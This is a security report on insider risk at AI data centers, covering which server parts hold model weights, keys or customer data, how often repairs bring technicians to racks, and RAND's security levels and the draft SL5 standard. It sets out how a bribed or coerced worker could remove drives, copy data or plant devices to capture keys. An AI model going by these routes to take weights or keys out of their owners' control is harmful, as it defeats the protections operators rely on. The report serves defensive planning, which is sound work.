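# Physical access to AI hardware: data-center technicians, repairs and disposal as an insider risk

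## The people who service AI hardware and what they could take

The computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models sit in data centers, where people must repair, upgrade and eventually dispose of them. Technicians replace dead drives, contractors repair pumps beside the racks, and drivers haul away old servers. These people have permission to be there, and the equipment within their reach may hold a company's model, its customers' data or the keys that protect both. Security specialists classify this danger as insider risk, meaning harm that comes through people an organization has let in.

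The American research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies and listed 38 ways someone could steal a model from an AI company. Seven of them involve physical access to machines. Others, such as bribery, extortion and compromised suppliers, can also involve the staff who service those machines.

### Who works on the machines

The work falls to several trades, and most of them do not answer to the company whose model is on the servers.

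| Worker | Usual employer | What the job normally involves touching |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's own technicians | The company that runs the servers | The inside of servers: drives, memory, accelerators, network cards |
| Remote hands | A colocation site (a data center whose owner rents space, power and cooling to customers with their own equipment) or its subcontractor | Whatever the customer's request names |
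| Field engineers | The manufacturer of the server or storage system, or a service partner | The faulty unit, its diagnostic logs and its built-in software; often the failed part goes back with them |
| Power and cooling contractors | The building's owner | Electrical panels, batteries, pumps and pipes; on liquid-cooled racks, also the hoses at the servers |
| Cleaners | The building's owner or a cleaning firm | Floors and the outside of racks |
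| Movers | A logistics firm | Whole servers, between rack, loading dock and truck |
| Disposal vendors | An IT asset disposition (ITAD) company, which collects, erases, resells or destroys retired equipment | Retired servers and loose drives, often at the vendor's own premises |

Remote-hands technicians have the least obvious limits. A colocation customer may be far from its own servers, so it orders physical work through a website and a local technician does it. Equinix's *About Smart Hands* lists many tasks that the colocation company's technicians will do, including installing, replacing or removing disk drives and memory, switching servers off and on, recording serial numbers, taking photographs, swapping backup tapes on a schedule and carrying equipment between the customer's cage and the loading dock. Equinix assigns a single technician to most requests, according to its *Smart Hands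 FAQs*. H5 Data Centers' *Remote Hands Services* describes a similar offer, from first installation to final shutdown.

The technician may not work for the data center. Evernex's *What are IT Remote Hands services and when should businesses use them?* describes colocation providers hiring external technicians to work on customers' equipment. Evernex sells such services and gives no figures, so its description shows only that the arrangement exists, not how common it is. Under this arrangement, two contracts separate the technician handling a drive from the company that owns the data on it.

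Workers can also reach hardware that their jobs don't involve. A cleaner has no reason to touch a server, but can reach one if the rack door is unlocked. RAND notes that services in general can give workers this kind of access, even when the work is unrelated to the sensitive system, as long as it brings them into the room.

### What the machines hold

A server stores data in several places, and the location determines what happens to the data when someone cuts the power or removes a part.

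DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a server's ordinary working memory, usually on modules that a technician can unclip. It loses its contents soon after the power goes off. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) uses the same basic technology but is stacked inside the package of an accelerator, the specialized processor that does most of an AI model's arithmetic. HBM holds a model's weights while the model is in use. A technician can't unclip it, so it leaves the building only with its accelerator.

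A solid-state drive (SSD) stores data in flash chips, which keep it without power, so a stolen drive is more serious than a stolen memory module.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer on the server's main board. Administrators use it to remotely start the machine, reinstall its software or read its sensors, and it works even when the main system is off. It has little room for data beyond passwords and settings, but anyone who controls it largely controls the server.

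Encryption at rest means that the system scrambles data before writing it to the drive. An encryption key, a string of random bits, turns the scrambled data back into the original, so a thief needs both the drive and the key to read the data. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so a technique too slow to copy a model may be fast enough to copy the key that decrypts it. RAND applies that reasoning to side-channel attacks, which infer data from a machine's electrical or acoustic emissions.

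Encryption at rest also gives less protection against someone who services a machine while it runs. The server must decrypt the weights to compute with them, so ordinary systems keep them unencrypted in memory during use. Confidential computing, a set of processor features that encrypt or isolate data in use, reduces this exposure on hardware that supports it.

### Why one copy of the weights is enough

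Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. To produce an answer, a program combines them with a numerical form of the user's question, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Anyone who has the weights, a program that arranges them correctly, and suitable computers can run the model.

RAND concentrates on weights because they are expensive to produce but cheap to use. Training takes thousands of processor-years, vast amounts of data and many unpublished techniques. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and knowledge of the model's architecture, or internal layout, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The developer's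 monitoring and usage limits do not apply to a stolen copy.

The owner cannot recall stolen model weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. This concern doesn't apply to models whose developers publish the weights, since anyone can download them, but a server that runs a published model may still hold customer data and keys.

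How much there is to carry follows from a short calculation:

storage size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model's parameters are its learned numbers, and the bytes each one takes up depend on how precisely the developer stores it. One trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte (TB) at one byte each, 2 TB at two bytes each, and 500 gigabytes (GB) at half a byte each.

Kimi K2, a published model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about one trillion parameters stored at roughly one byte each, so its estimated size is about 1,000 GB. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, gives the download size as 958.52 GB, about 4 percent below that estimate.

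In May 2026 the memory manufacturer Micron began shipping a 245 TB SSD, which it describes as the largest on the market (*Redefining rack-scale density with breakthrough energy efficiency versus hard drives*, 2026). Its stated capacity is enough for 245 copies of a one-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Most drives in service are much smaller, but a drive of only a few terabytes could hold one copy.

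Carrying a drive out of a data center generates no network traffic. This complicates RAND's working assumption that the size of frontier models makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent. The assumption holds for copying over a network, where sending 1 TB at 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours, long enough for a monitoring system to raise an alarm.

Still, a thief who pulls one drive may get nothing usable. Developers split large models into many files. Moonshot AI's page for a later model, *Kimi K2.7 Code*, lists 64 numbered weight files, many of them just under 10 GB. Storage systems may then spread those files, or pieces of them, across many drives for speed and to protect against failures. A drive from such a system holds fragments of a model, which will not run. If the operator also encrypts the drive and keeps the key elsewhere, the thief cannot read the fragments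 either. Both protections depend on how the operator has set up its storage, and a worker who takes a whole server may take every piece.

### Removing a part, copying data, altering a machine

An insider here is anyone allowed on site, whether or not they are an employee. Some insiders are careless, such as a technician who throws a failed drive in an ordinary bin. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm. Other insiders act for someone else because of money, threats or a prior arrangement.

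RAND describes how outsiders recruit people who service AI hardware through bribery, coercion and placement. A recruiter can hide who is asking and choose a story to suit the listener, so the person who takes the money may believe the task is a product trial or a harmless favor. The recruiter may later coerce that person by threatening to expose the favor. Placement takes longer, because the adversary trains someone to be a strong job candidate and then waits for them to be hired. Each method works on contractors' staff as well as the AI company's own, and the AI company rarely does its contractors' hiring.

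Once inside, a worker can do three quite different kinds of damage.

The most straightforward form of theft is carrying out a drive, a memory module or an entire server. Staff can detect the loss if they check the inventory, but repairs make this harder because technicians often have a legitimate reason to remove parts.

A worker can copy data from a machine or drive and take the copy home without removing any hardware, so a stock check will not detect the theft. Only records of the machine's activity, or someone watching, can reveal it. People whose jobs include connecting to equipment, such as field engineers running diagnostics, have the greatest opportunity to copy data this way.

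A worker can add a device to a machine or change its software so that the theft happens after the machine returns to service, when legitimate users log in or the machine decrypts its data. Even if an intruder cannot read the stored data, the added device or software can capture a password or key the next time an authorized person uses one. RAND therefore concludes that encryption alone does not stop an attacker with physical access.

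Encryption at rest protects data well if a drive is stolen, but it does little to stop someone copying data from a running server and almost nothing to prevent tampering. The main risk also varies by job. Disposal vendors receive machines that have left service, so the main concern is the data still on them. Cleaners and cooling contractors work near machines that will keep running after they leave, and a few unsupervised minutes may be enough to tamper with one.

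### RAND's evidence on physical access

RAND judges that, in most cases, someone who can physically reach a system can gain meaningful access to the sensitive information on it. It lists burglary and impersonation as ways to get physical access, but also authorized maintenance, cleaning or support work. Waste disposal is another common route on its list. RAND rates this route as easy and low-risk for an attacker when an organization throws out storage devices without wiping or destroying them, because the attacker never has to enter the building.

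The cases behind this concern come from other industries. Attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. In the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program, a mechanic allegedly connected a USB device either to the control systems or to an engineer's machine. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the planners set up several front companies to get the mechanic inside. The 2013 breach at the retailer Target often comes up in discussions of building contractors, but it is poor evidence of what a repairman with physical access to a server might do. The attackers logged in to Target's network with credentials stolen from a heating and cooling contractor, and RAND classes the breach as a supply-chain attack.

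The bank and Stuxnet cases show that determined adversaries have used service roles as cover, and both involved tampering. But the targets were bank computers and centrifuge controls, which are quite different from a rack of accelerators, and the cases don't show how often this happens.

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but their estimates of how feasible particular physical and human attacks are varied widely, much more than their estimates for ordinary hacking. Attackers often regard physical crime as riskier than hacking because they are more likely to be caught and the penalties are heavier. RAND thinks this deterrent is weak when access is easy, since a capable adversary can hire local criminals anonymously. Of RAND's five Security Levels, only the third and above include insiders in the threat model. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference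 Data Centers* describes a design meant to withstand the most capable states. The design restricts physical access much further, and the paper lists that restriction among the constraints that make the design unsuitable for general use.

RAND reports that almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 U.S. data breaches made public by government bodies involved some physical element, though it cautions that its source may define "physical element" differently. The source is Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects breach notifications. In its older records, "physical" meant paper documents that someone lost, threw away or stole. According to its *Data Breach Chronology Archive (2005-2018) Available Here*, a missing hard drive counted as a portable device, along with laptops and phones, and a missing server counted as a stationary computer. RAND does not say which of these categories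 it added together, so the 12 percent may include many cases of lost patient files and laptops left in cars.

More recent figures are far lower. For 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse classified 50 of 4,080 breaches, about 1 percent, under a single category for physical documents and portable devices, and 21 under insiders. The method was unknown for half of the breaches. Excluding those raises the share for documents and devices to only about 2.4 percent.

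Neither percentage is a rate for AI data centers. The database consists of notices that organizations must file when personal information gets out, and a technician's theft of model weights would not ordinarily trigger such a notice.

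## Finding which components hold weights, keys or data

An operator has to know which parts can hold data before it can decide who may touch or remove them. Besides its drives, a modern AI server has dozens of smaller memories on its circuit boards, and a few of them hold passwords, keys or customers' data.

### The parts of an eight-accelerator server

The DGX B300 is a typical current server. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 User Guide* (2025) lists eight accelerators with 288 GB of memory each, about 2.3 TB in total, which is enough for two copies of a one-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The server also has 2 TB of ordinary memory as standard, two boot drives for the operating system, and eight 3.84 TB cache drives, which keep frequently used files close to the accelerators. Eight network cards link it to other servers. Two data-processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with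 their own processors, handle storage and management traffic.

What each part holds varies by operator, and who replaces it depends on the support contract, so the entries below describe common practice.

| Component | Keeps data without power? | What it is likely to hold | Encryption | Who usually replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory (HBM) | No | Weights in use, customers' prompts and the model's answers | Readable while in use | Operator's technician or manufacturer's engineer, together with the accelerator |
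| Flash on the accelerator board | Yes | Built-in software and settings | Manufacturer's signature guards against changes | Same as above |
| Host memory (DRAM) | No | Weights on their way to the accelerators, keys to open drives | Only if the operator enables it | Operator's technician or remote hands |
| Boot drives | Yes | Operating system, logs, saved passwords | Optional | Operator's technician or remote hands |
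| Cache drives | Yes | Copies of weights, training data | Often built in, but needs a lock | Operator's technician or remote hands |
| Storage controller | Sometimes | Data waiting to reach the drives | Varies | Technician or manufacturer's engineer |
| BMC | Yes | Administrators' passwords, network settings, event logs | Varies | Technician or manufacturer's engineer |
| Network cards | Yes | Built-in software and settings | Rarely relevant | Technician |
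| DPUs | Yes | Their own operating system, passwords for storage | Optional | Technician or manufacturer's engineer |
| Security chip (TPM) | Yes | Keys that unlock drives | Chip resists reading | Whoever replaces the board that carries it |
| Switches | Yes | Operating system, settings, passwords | Varies | Network technician |
| Separate storage servers | Yes | Every saved version of the model, training data | Common, but depends on settings | Operator's technician or storage company's engineer |

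Confidential computing encrypts the traffic between the processor and the accelerator. On NVIDIA's H100, an older accelerator, code and data still sit unencrypted in the accelerator's own memory while it runs, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). Confidential computing's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the chip package to probe the memory inside, which would probably destroy the chip. The board also permanently keeps small amounts of data, none of it weights. One small memory chip can store whether confidential computing is on, and NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each accelerator during manufacture.

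NVIDIA describes the cache drives as self-encrypting and the boot drives as "software encryptable". A self-encrypting drive encrypts everything it stores using a key inside the drive, but until someone sets a lock, it decrypts the data for any computer that reads it. An inventory therefore needs to record whether the operator has set the lock and where the operator keeps the password.

Some parts are removed together. In the DGX B300, the network cards share a sliding tray with the accelerators, and the BMC sits on a small replaceable control module. In the comparable PowerEdge XE9780, Dell also solders the trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that stores encryption keys, to the control module. A technician who replaces that module because of a BMC fault may also take away the chip that unlocks the server's drives. Passwords saved in the BMC put other machines at risk if the operator reuses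 them. In its *Security* guidance for the DGX B200, NVIDIA recommends connecting the BMC port to a dedicated network behind a firewall.

Rack-scale systems spread one computer across a cabinet. NVIDIA's systems have compute trays, which hold the processors and accelerators, and switch trays, which connect them. The switch trays store no weights, but they run a Linux-based operating system, so they need the same treatment as a server.

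NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* let customers with DGX A100 and H100 servers pay to keep failed drives instead of returning them. Customers can also pay for a broader version that covers every component, because parts may still hold sensitive data.

### Statements of volatility

Manufacturers document these memories in a statement of volatility, which lists the memories in a product and marks each one as volatile (it loses its contents without power) or non-volatile (it keeps them). Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a 2021 server for AI work, has more than forty entries. For each one, Dell gives the size and purpose and says whether ordinary programs can write to it, how data gets in and what prevents changes.

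Most entries are for parts that hold only a few kilobytes of factory settings, such as voltage regulators, riser cards and power supplies. A few are worth an operator's attention. The BMC has 8 GB of flash for its software. The TPM stores encryption keys in 128 bytes. A chip in the front control panel keeps a copy of the server's event log, and any program can write to the internal USB drive.

Dell's list includes an 8 GB flash chip on the storage controller, the card that manages a group of drives. If the power fails, the controller copies data that has not yet reached the drives into this chip. Dell correctly answers "No" to whether user programs can write to it, because the controller does the writing. But an operator who kept only the entries marked "Yes" would miss a chip that may contain customers' files.

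The statement also omits the accelerators and main drives, the parts most likely to hold weights, because Dell separately documents options that are not soldered to the main board. Dell appears to have swapped the labels "flash" and "RAM" for one logic chip. The error is small, but it is a reason to query any entry that looks odd.

To build an inventory, an operator can work through these steps:

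1. Get the statement for the exact server model, then one for each option it contains, including accelerators, network cards, DPUs, storage controllers and drives.
2. Mark every non-volatile part and find out what writes to it, including the server's own controllers.
3. Record whether the part comes out on its own or only with a larger board.
4. Compare the list with an opened server, since earlier repairs may have changed the parts.

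Getting the statements can take some effort. The support page for Dell's *PowerEdge XE9680L*, a newer eight-accelerator server, lists one that Dell updated in April 2025. AManu5, a user of Intel's support forum, had to explain why they needed a statement before Intel would consider supplying it. NVIDIA uses a more helpful form for its Jetson Thor, a small module for robots and other devices: it includes the steps for clearing each memory. For the module's 128 GB of working memory, the step is to turn off the power. (Traces can survive for a short time, as with any memory of this type.)

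### How much of a model one drive holds

Storage servers rarely keep a large file on one drive. *Striping* cuts a file into pieces and writes them to several drives, so the drives can all read at once. *Erasure coding* adds extra pieces, calculated from the originals, so the system can rebuild whatever a failed drive held. An "8+2" scheme stores every eight pieces of data with two extra ones, on ten different drives. Any eight of the ten pieces are enough to recover the data.

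Suppose a cluster stores a 1 TB checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model, and spreads it evenly. The amount on each drive is:

data per drive = checkpoint size × (data pieces + extra pieces) ÷ data pieces ÷ number of drives

With 8+2 erasure coding spread evenly over 100 drives, 1,000 GB of data takes up 1,000 GB × 10 ÷ 8 ÷ 100 = 12.5 GB on each drive. Other layouts give very different amounts per drive.

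| Layout for a 1 TB checkpoint | On one drive |
|---|---|
| Two mirrored drives, each a full copy | 1,000 GB |
| Striping over eight cache drives, no extra pieces | 125 GB |
| 8+2 coding over 10 drives | 125 GB |
| Three full copies spread over 100 drives | 30 GB |
| 8+2 coding over 100 drives | 12.5 GB |
| 8+2 coding over 1,000 drives | 1.25 GB |

Of the 12.5 GB, about 10 GB is original data, or 1 percent of the model, in scattered pieces that will not run. Each drive in a mirrored pair, by contrast, holds a full copy of the data. Boot drives are commonly mirrored, and the specification sheet for Dell's *PowerEdge XE9680L* lists two in a mirrored pair. What a cache drive holds depends on the setup. If the operator uses each one separately, a single 3.84 TB drive from a DGX B300 could hold three complete copies of the model.

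Striping also does little to protect small secrets. A customer's message or a 32-byte encryption key can fit inside one piece, and anyone who has the drive can read it unless the operator encrypts the data. Striping doesn't help either when a disposal vendor collects the whole cluster at once, since the vendor then has all the pieces.

### How often something breaks

Every repair gives someone a reason to open a server. Most published figures cover interruptions to training runs, where one failed accelerator can halt thousands of others.

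The best-known figure for hardware failures comes from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 in 2024. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 accelerators, or one for every 50,000 hours of accelerator time. Some were probably software faults, judging by Meta's later data. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) classified 678 interruptions to a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common kind) and attributed 78 percent to hardware. Accelerator memory, which holds the weights in use, was the largest single cause, at 22.9 percent.

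Several other sources give failure rates for different systems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 accelerators. *GPUAlert* (2026) cites a study of Meta's research clusters in which jobs on 1,024 accelerators ran for an average of about 7.9 hours before their first failure. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month and that many failures needed repair by the manufacturer. For comparison, the table scales each rate to a site of 100,000 accelerators, assuming a constant failure rate and eight accelerators per server.

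| Source | Reported rate | Per week at 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* | 419 in 54 days on 16,384 | 330 |
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 17 in 55 days on 504 | 430 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, measured at 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 200 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimate for 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 560 |
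| Meta's research clusters, in *GPUAlert* | First failure after 7.9 hours on 1,024 | 2,080 |
| IBM, in *ReviveMoE* | 2 to 5 percent a month | 60 to 145, if the percentage refers to servers |

The figure for the research clusters is probably too high for this purpose. Failures tend to be more frequent early in a run, so a rate based on the time to the first one overstates the continuing rate. Meta's two other figures are also inconsistent. With eight accelerators per server, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day works out to one every 50 minutes at a site of this size, but the estimate is one every 18 minutes.

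### Restarts, resets and repairs

Many of these interruptions can be fixed without anyone touching the hardware. *Leto* (2026) separates failures after which training can resume on the same machines from those that need a reset, repair or replacement. The share of failures that a restart can fix varies widely. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, but a study of 256 accelerators found that restarting the training programs could resolve 73 percent.

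*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between accelerator errors and replacements. It counts serious errors in the logs of Delta, a University of Illinois research computer, after merging repeated messages that came within five seconds of each other. Over 895 days, Delta's 448 A100 accelerators logged 14,821 errors, and staff replaced four of the accelerators. Its 608 newer H100s logged 1,821 errors over 146 days, and staff replaced two.

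The large gap needs careful interpretation, since more than half of the A100 errors were of a type that faulty programs can cause. But even serious errors often cleared with a reset or reboot. Staff had to stop sending work to the server, wait for current jobs to finish and restart it, which took 23 hours in one case, but nobody had to go to the rack. A reset often fixes memory errors too, because the accelerator can then replace a faulty row of memory with a spare.

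Delta replaced accelerators at a rate of about 0.4 percent a year for A100s and 0.8 percent for H100s. At those rates, a site with 100,000 accelerators would replace 7 to 16 a week. Six replacements are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and Delta's accelerators were busy only about half the time or less, so a site that trains models around the clock could replace several times more. These figures also exclude all other server parts.

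### Weekly repairs at a site of 100,000 accelerators

A rough estimate of hands-on repairs combines the two kinds of evidence:

repairs per week = interruptions per week × share that a restart does not fix

The low end uses Meta's measured rate and the 256-accelerator study (200 × 27 percent = 54). The high end uses Meta's estimate for 100,000 accelerators and the ByteDance jobs (560 × 77 percent = about 430). The high end would be too high if remote resets fix some of those failures. One bad machine can also interrupt training repeatedly. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

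Two cross-checks suggest a number nearer the low end. About 60 percent of Meta's interruptions came from parts a technician could replace, such as accelerators, drives and cables, which gives 120 a week at the measured rate. IBM's rate gives 60 to 145 a week if it refers to servers. Around 100 a week, or 14 a day, is reasonable for planning. A site of this size has 12,500 servers, so technicians would open the equivalent of two in five each year.

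That still misses faults that don't interrupt training. If every server had ten drives, like the DGX B300, the site would have 125,000 of them before counting storage servers, and each 1 percent that failed in a year would add 24 replacements a week. Some failures also prevent a drive from being overwritten. Salpekar and colleagues describe a software bug inside some drives that left them read-only, though they can still hold data.

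Network faults also bring people to the racks, although cables hold no data. Estimates of how often network links fail differ widely. *MCCL* (2026) cites an illustration in which each link between a server and a switch lasts five years on average, which would mean about 385 failures a week across 100,000 links. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057 percent of such links failed each month, which would mean about 13 failures a week across the same number of links. Alibaba's figure deserves more weight because it was measured, while the five-year life is an assumption, but it describes only one company's network.

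Few of these repairs are urgent if the site has spare machines. Meta can keep a few accelerators on standby to take over from failed ones, according to Salpekar and colleagues. Cui and colleagues calculated that a large site might need about 5 percent extra capacity to keep jobs running 99.9 percent of the time. With that margin, the operator can group repairs into scheduled visits instead of sending a technician in alone at night.

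## Deciding how much protection to require

An operator that expects dozens of repairs a week has to decide how much protection each one needs. A locked door and a visitor log may be enough at a site that runs published models, but a site with an unreleased model may need guards, searches and an escort for every contractor. The best-known scale for this choice, from RAND's 2024 study of model theft, sorts attackers into five categories and pairs each with a Security Level (SL).

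### Five attackers and five levels

RAND ranks attacking operations by their money, skills, staff and existing access, and each category can do everything the lower ones can. A system at a given security level can probably stop an operation of the same rank, although RAND claims only that this is plausible for security level 5 (SL5). Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it adds on physical access |
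|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | The ordinary protection of a cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attempts | Guards, entry for authorized people only, limits on visitors and a log of their visits |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees and other insiders | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for unauthorized devices, tests of physical security |
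| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 a year | More guards and electronic surveillance, a log of all access, a ban on devices near the equipment |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Still more guards, supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous device inspections |

RAND asked its experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each kind of attack against an average technology company with SL1 protection. It then placed each defense in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the corresponding attack. The scores are less precise than they appear, because most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks and RAND settled on a "center of mass" of their opinions. Opinions varied most on physical and human attacks, so the level at which a guard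 or a search becomes necessary is less certain than the level for, say, software updates.

For people who service equipment, the biggest change comes between SL2 and SL3. SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A bribed technician with a badge and a valid work order meets SL2's entry rules. At SL3, the operator must assume that an attacker may already have access, and RAND extends this concern to the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

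RAND's summary lists include careful disposal of printed paper at SL2 but have no rule for failed or retired drives. Rules for drives enter indirectly at SL3, through SP 800-171, a U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for contractors that hold sensitive government information. It requires them to supervise maintenance workers who lack access rights and to sanitize storage media before disposal or reuse. An operator that worked only from RAND's lists could miss both duties.

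RAND presents the levels as a way to calibrate security, not as a compliance regime, and does not say which level a given model needs. It advises organizations to make one level work properly before spending heavily on the next. It also warns that strong defenses against hacking do not make up for weak physical ones, because a thief needs only one route to the weights, such as an extra, less secure copy. A failed cache drive in an unlocked returns bin could be that copy, whatever level the rest of the site has reached.

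### The draft standard for SL5

RAND outlined SL5 and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. In March 2026 it published the first draft, version 0.1, of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues).

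The assumed adversary is an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, using methods years ahead of public knowledge. It may recruit insiders, tamper with supplies or break in. The assets to protect include the weights, research software, and the data that enters and leaves the models. The aim is also to keep all of these available and unaltered, which matters for servicing because a technician who steals nothing could still sabotage a machine.

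The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls. An overlay keeps the catalog's wording and adds instructions or stricter values for a particular use. The draft covers 43 controls from ten of the catalog's families. Thiergart and colleagues chose them because they take years to arrange. Some, for example, require building work or features that chipmakers must design into accelerators.

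The physical plan has Red Zones and Black Zones. Red Zones contain all the equipment that can reach protected information, and Black Zones have no network path to that information. Operators build Red Zones to an adapted version of the U.S. government's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Visitors enter a Red Zone through a pair of interlocking doors, and anyone without the top clearance, including vendors, needs a continuous escort.

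Within the protected network, the machines that work directly with weights sit in Weight Enclaves. Each enclave stays in one building, runs only approved and signed software, and has a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. The authors have not set the limit, but simple arithmetic gives the scale:

time to leak = size of the weights ÷ permitted speed

To make a 1 TB model take at least a year to leak, a data center would have to limit outbound traffic to about 250 kilobits per second, roughly 400 times slower than a 100-megabit connection. This works only because the weights are much larger than the answers a model normally sends out.

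The limit on data transfers does not stop someone from carrying out a drive in a pocket, and it creates a new reason to move drives. When one enclave needs to send another more data than the limit allows, the draft permits only encrypted physical media. A developer that trains one model at several sites might therefore routinely move drives between them, and would need to protect each drive in transit and sanitize it at the end of its life.

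### What the draft leaves open for repair and disposal

SP 800-53 has one family of controls for maintenance and another for media protection, which covers storing, transporting and sanitizing drives. The draft includes ten families, but neither of these. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete overlay on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's baseline for cloud systems that hold classified information up to Secret, which in turn draws on other government baselines. These baselines already contain rules on maintenance staff and erasing media, so the complete overlay may not have the same gap.

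Still, generic rules leave questions open for a site full of accelerators. A manufacturer's engineer usually brings diagnostic software, but an enclave runs only software that the operator has tested and signed in advance, so the operator has to either approve those tools before anything breaks or take the faulty server out of the enclave first. The draft also has no rule on whether a failed accelerator may go back to its maker under an RMA (return merchandise authorization). Accelerators must have tamper protection, which may erase secrets when it detects an attack, but an operator can't assume that this protection still works on a broken one.

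Some of these answers affect the building. If failed parts may never leave a Red Zone intact, the operator needs somewhere inside it to store and destroy them. The paper puts long-lead items first because they are hard to add later, as a destruction room would be. The team is already building mock SL5 data centers with AI developers, according to a biography published by MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers.

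### RAND's design for a sealed inference site

Thiergart and colleagues try to protect a working research company. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), RAND proposed a narrower target, a purpose-built SL5 site that only runs finished models (inference). The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers use mathematical proofs to check the most important components and the rules for passing data between parts. RAND believes operators could build such a site today with proven technology. This is a notable change from its 2024 view of SL5, but it depends on giving up much of what an ordinary data center does.

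The design calls for restricted physical access, limited connections and fixed software. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next step would be detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that the technology is ready has not yet been tested against a real repair schedule.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) illustrates what restricted access could mean. Comer and Young started with the losses they wanted to prevent and removed every process step and feature they could do without. The resulting AI data center has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what can physically come in. They also decided that its users could tolerate delays and interruptions.

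The staffing limits are more realistic for a site that can tolerate interruptions. At the planning rate of about 100 hands-on repairs a week for 100,000 accelerators, a site with 1,000 would need about one a week. If its users can wait, the operator can leave broken servers switched off in their racks and bring in a vetted team every few months. A commercial service that promises constant availability is much less able to do this. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside", but their slides include no measured comparison.

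### What companies publish and where they stand

AI developers mostly describe their security by the kinds of attackers it is meant to stop. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 used RAND's scale, recommending SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic announced stronger protection for its weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said the protection was meant to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders, such as people with lasting access to systems that process weights. Some service staff could be in that group.

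Developers often rent their computers, so hardware disposal is usually the cloud provider's job. Amazon Web Services states that it follows NIST's guidelines for erasing media and keeps customers' storage media under its control until it has securely decommissioned them. This is more specific than most developers' policies, but it is the company's own description of its practice. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic sets a stricter goal, that the provider should be able to run a model while assuring the model's owner that the provider cannot read the weights. Computing on weights that stay encrypted throughout is not yet practical at this scale.

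No company publishes enough for an outsider to assign it a Security Level with confidence. The most specific estimate comes from a May 2025 talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, by Lisa Thiergart, co-leader of the SL5 Task Force. Her impression was that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well below. She knows the companies well, but she also leads a campaign for higher security, and the estimate is now more than a year old.

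The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) consulted 21 experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* and found no security standard written specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting with an overlay on a proven baseline, the form the Task Force chose. Government work is at an earlier stage. NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, identifies gaps and gives basic recommendations.

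### Legal duties to protect weights

The clearest legal reference to hardware is in the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the EU's more detailed but voluntary *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, signatories agree to choose the attackers they will defend against, including insiders. For unreleased weights, the measures include a register of every device and location that holds them, encryption in storage and transport, physical access for required staff only, and regular inspections for unauthorized people or devices. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same goals. The register should include failed drives, but the operator has to keep it current through each repair.

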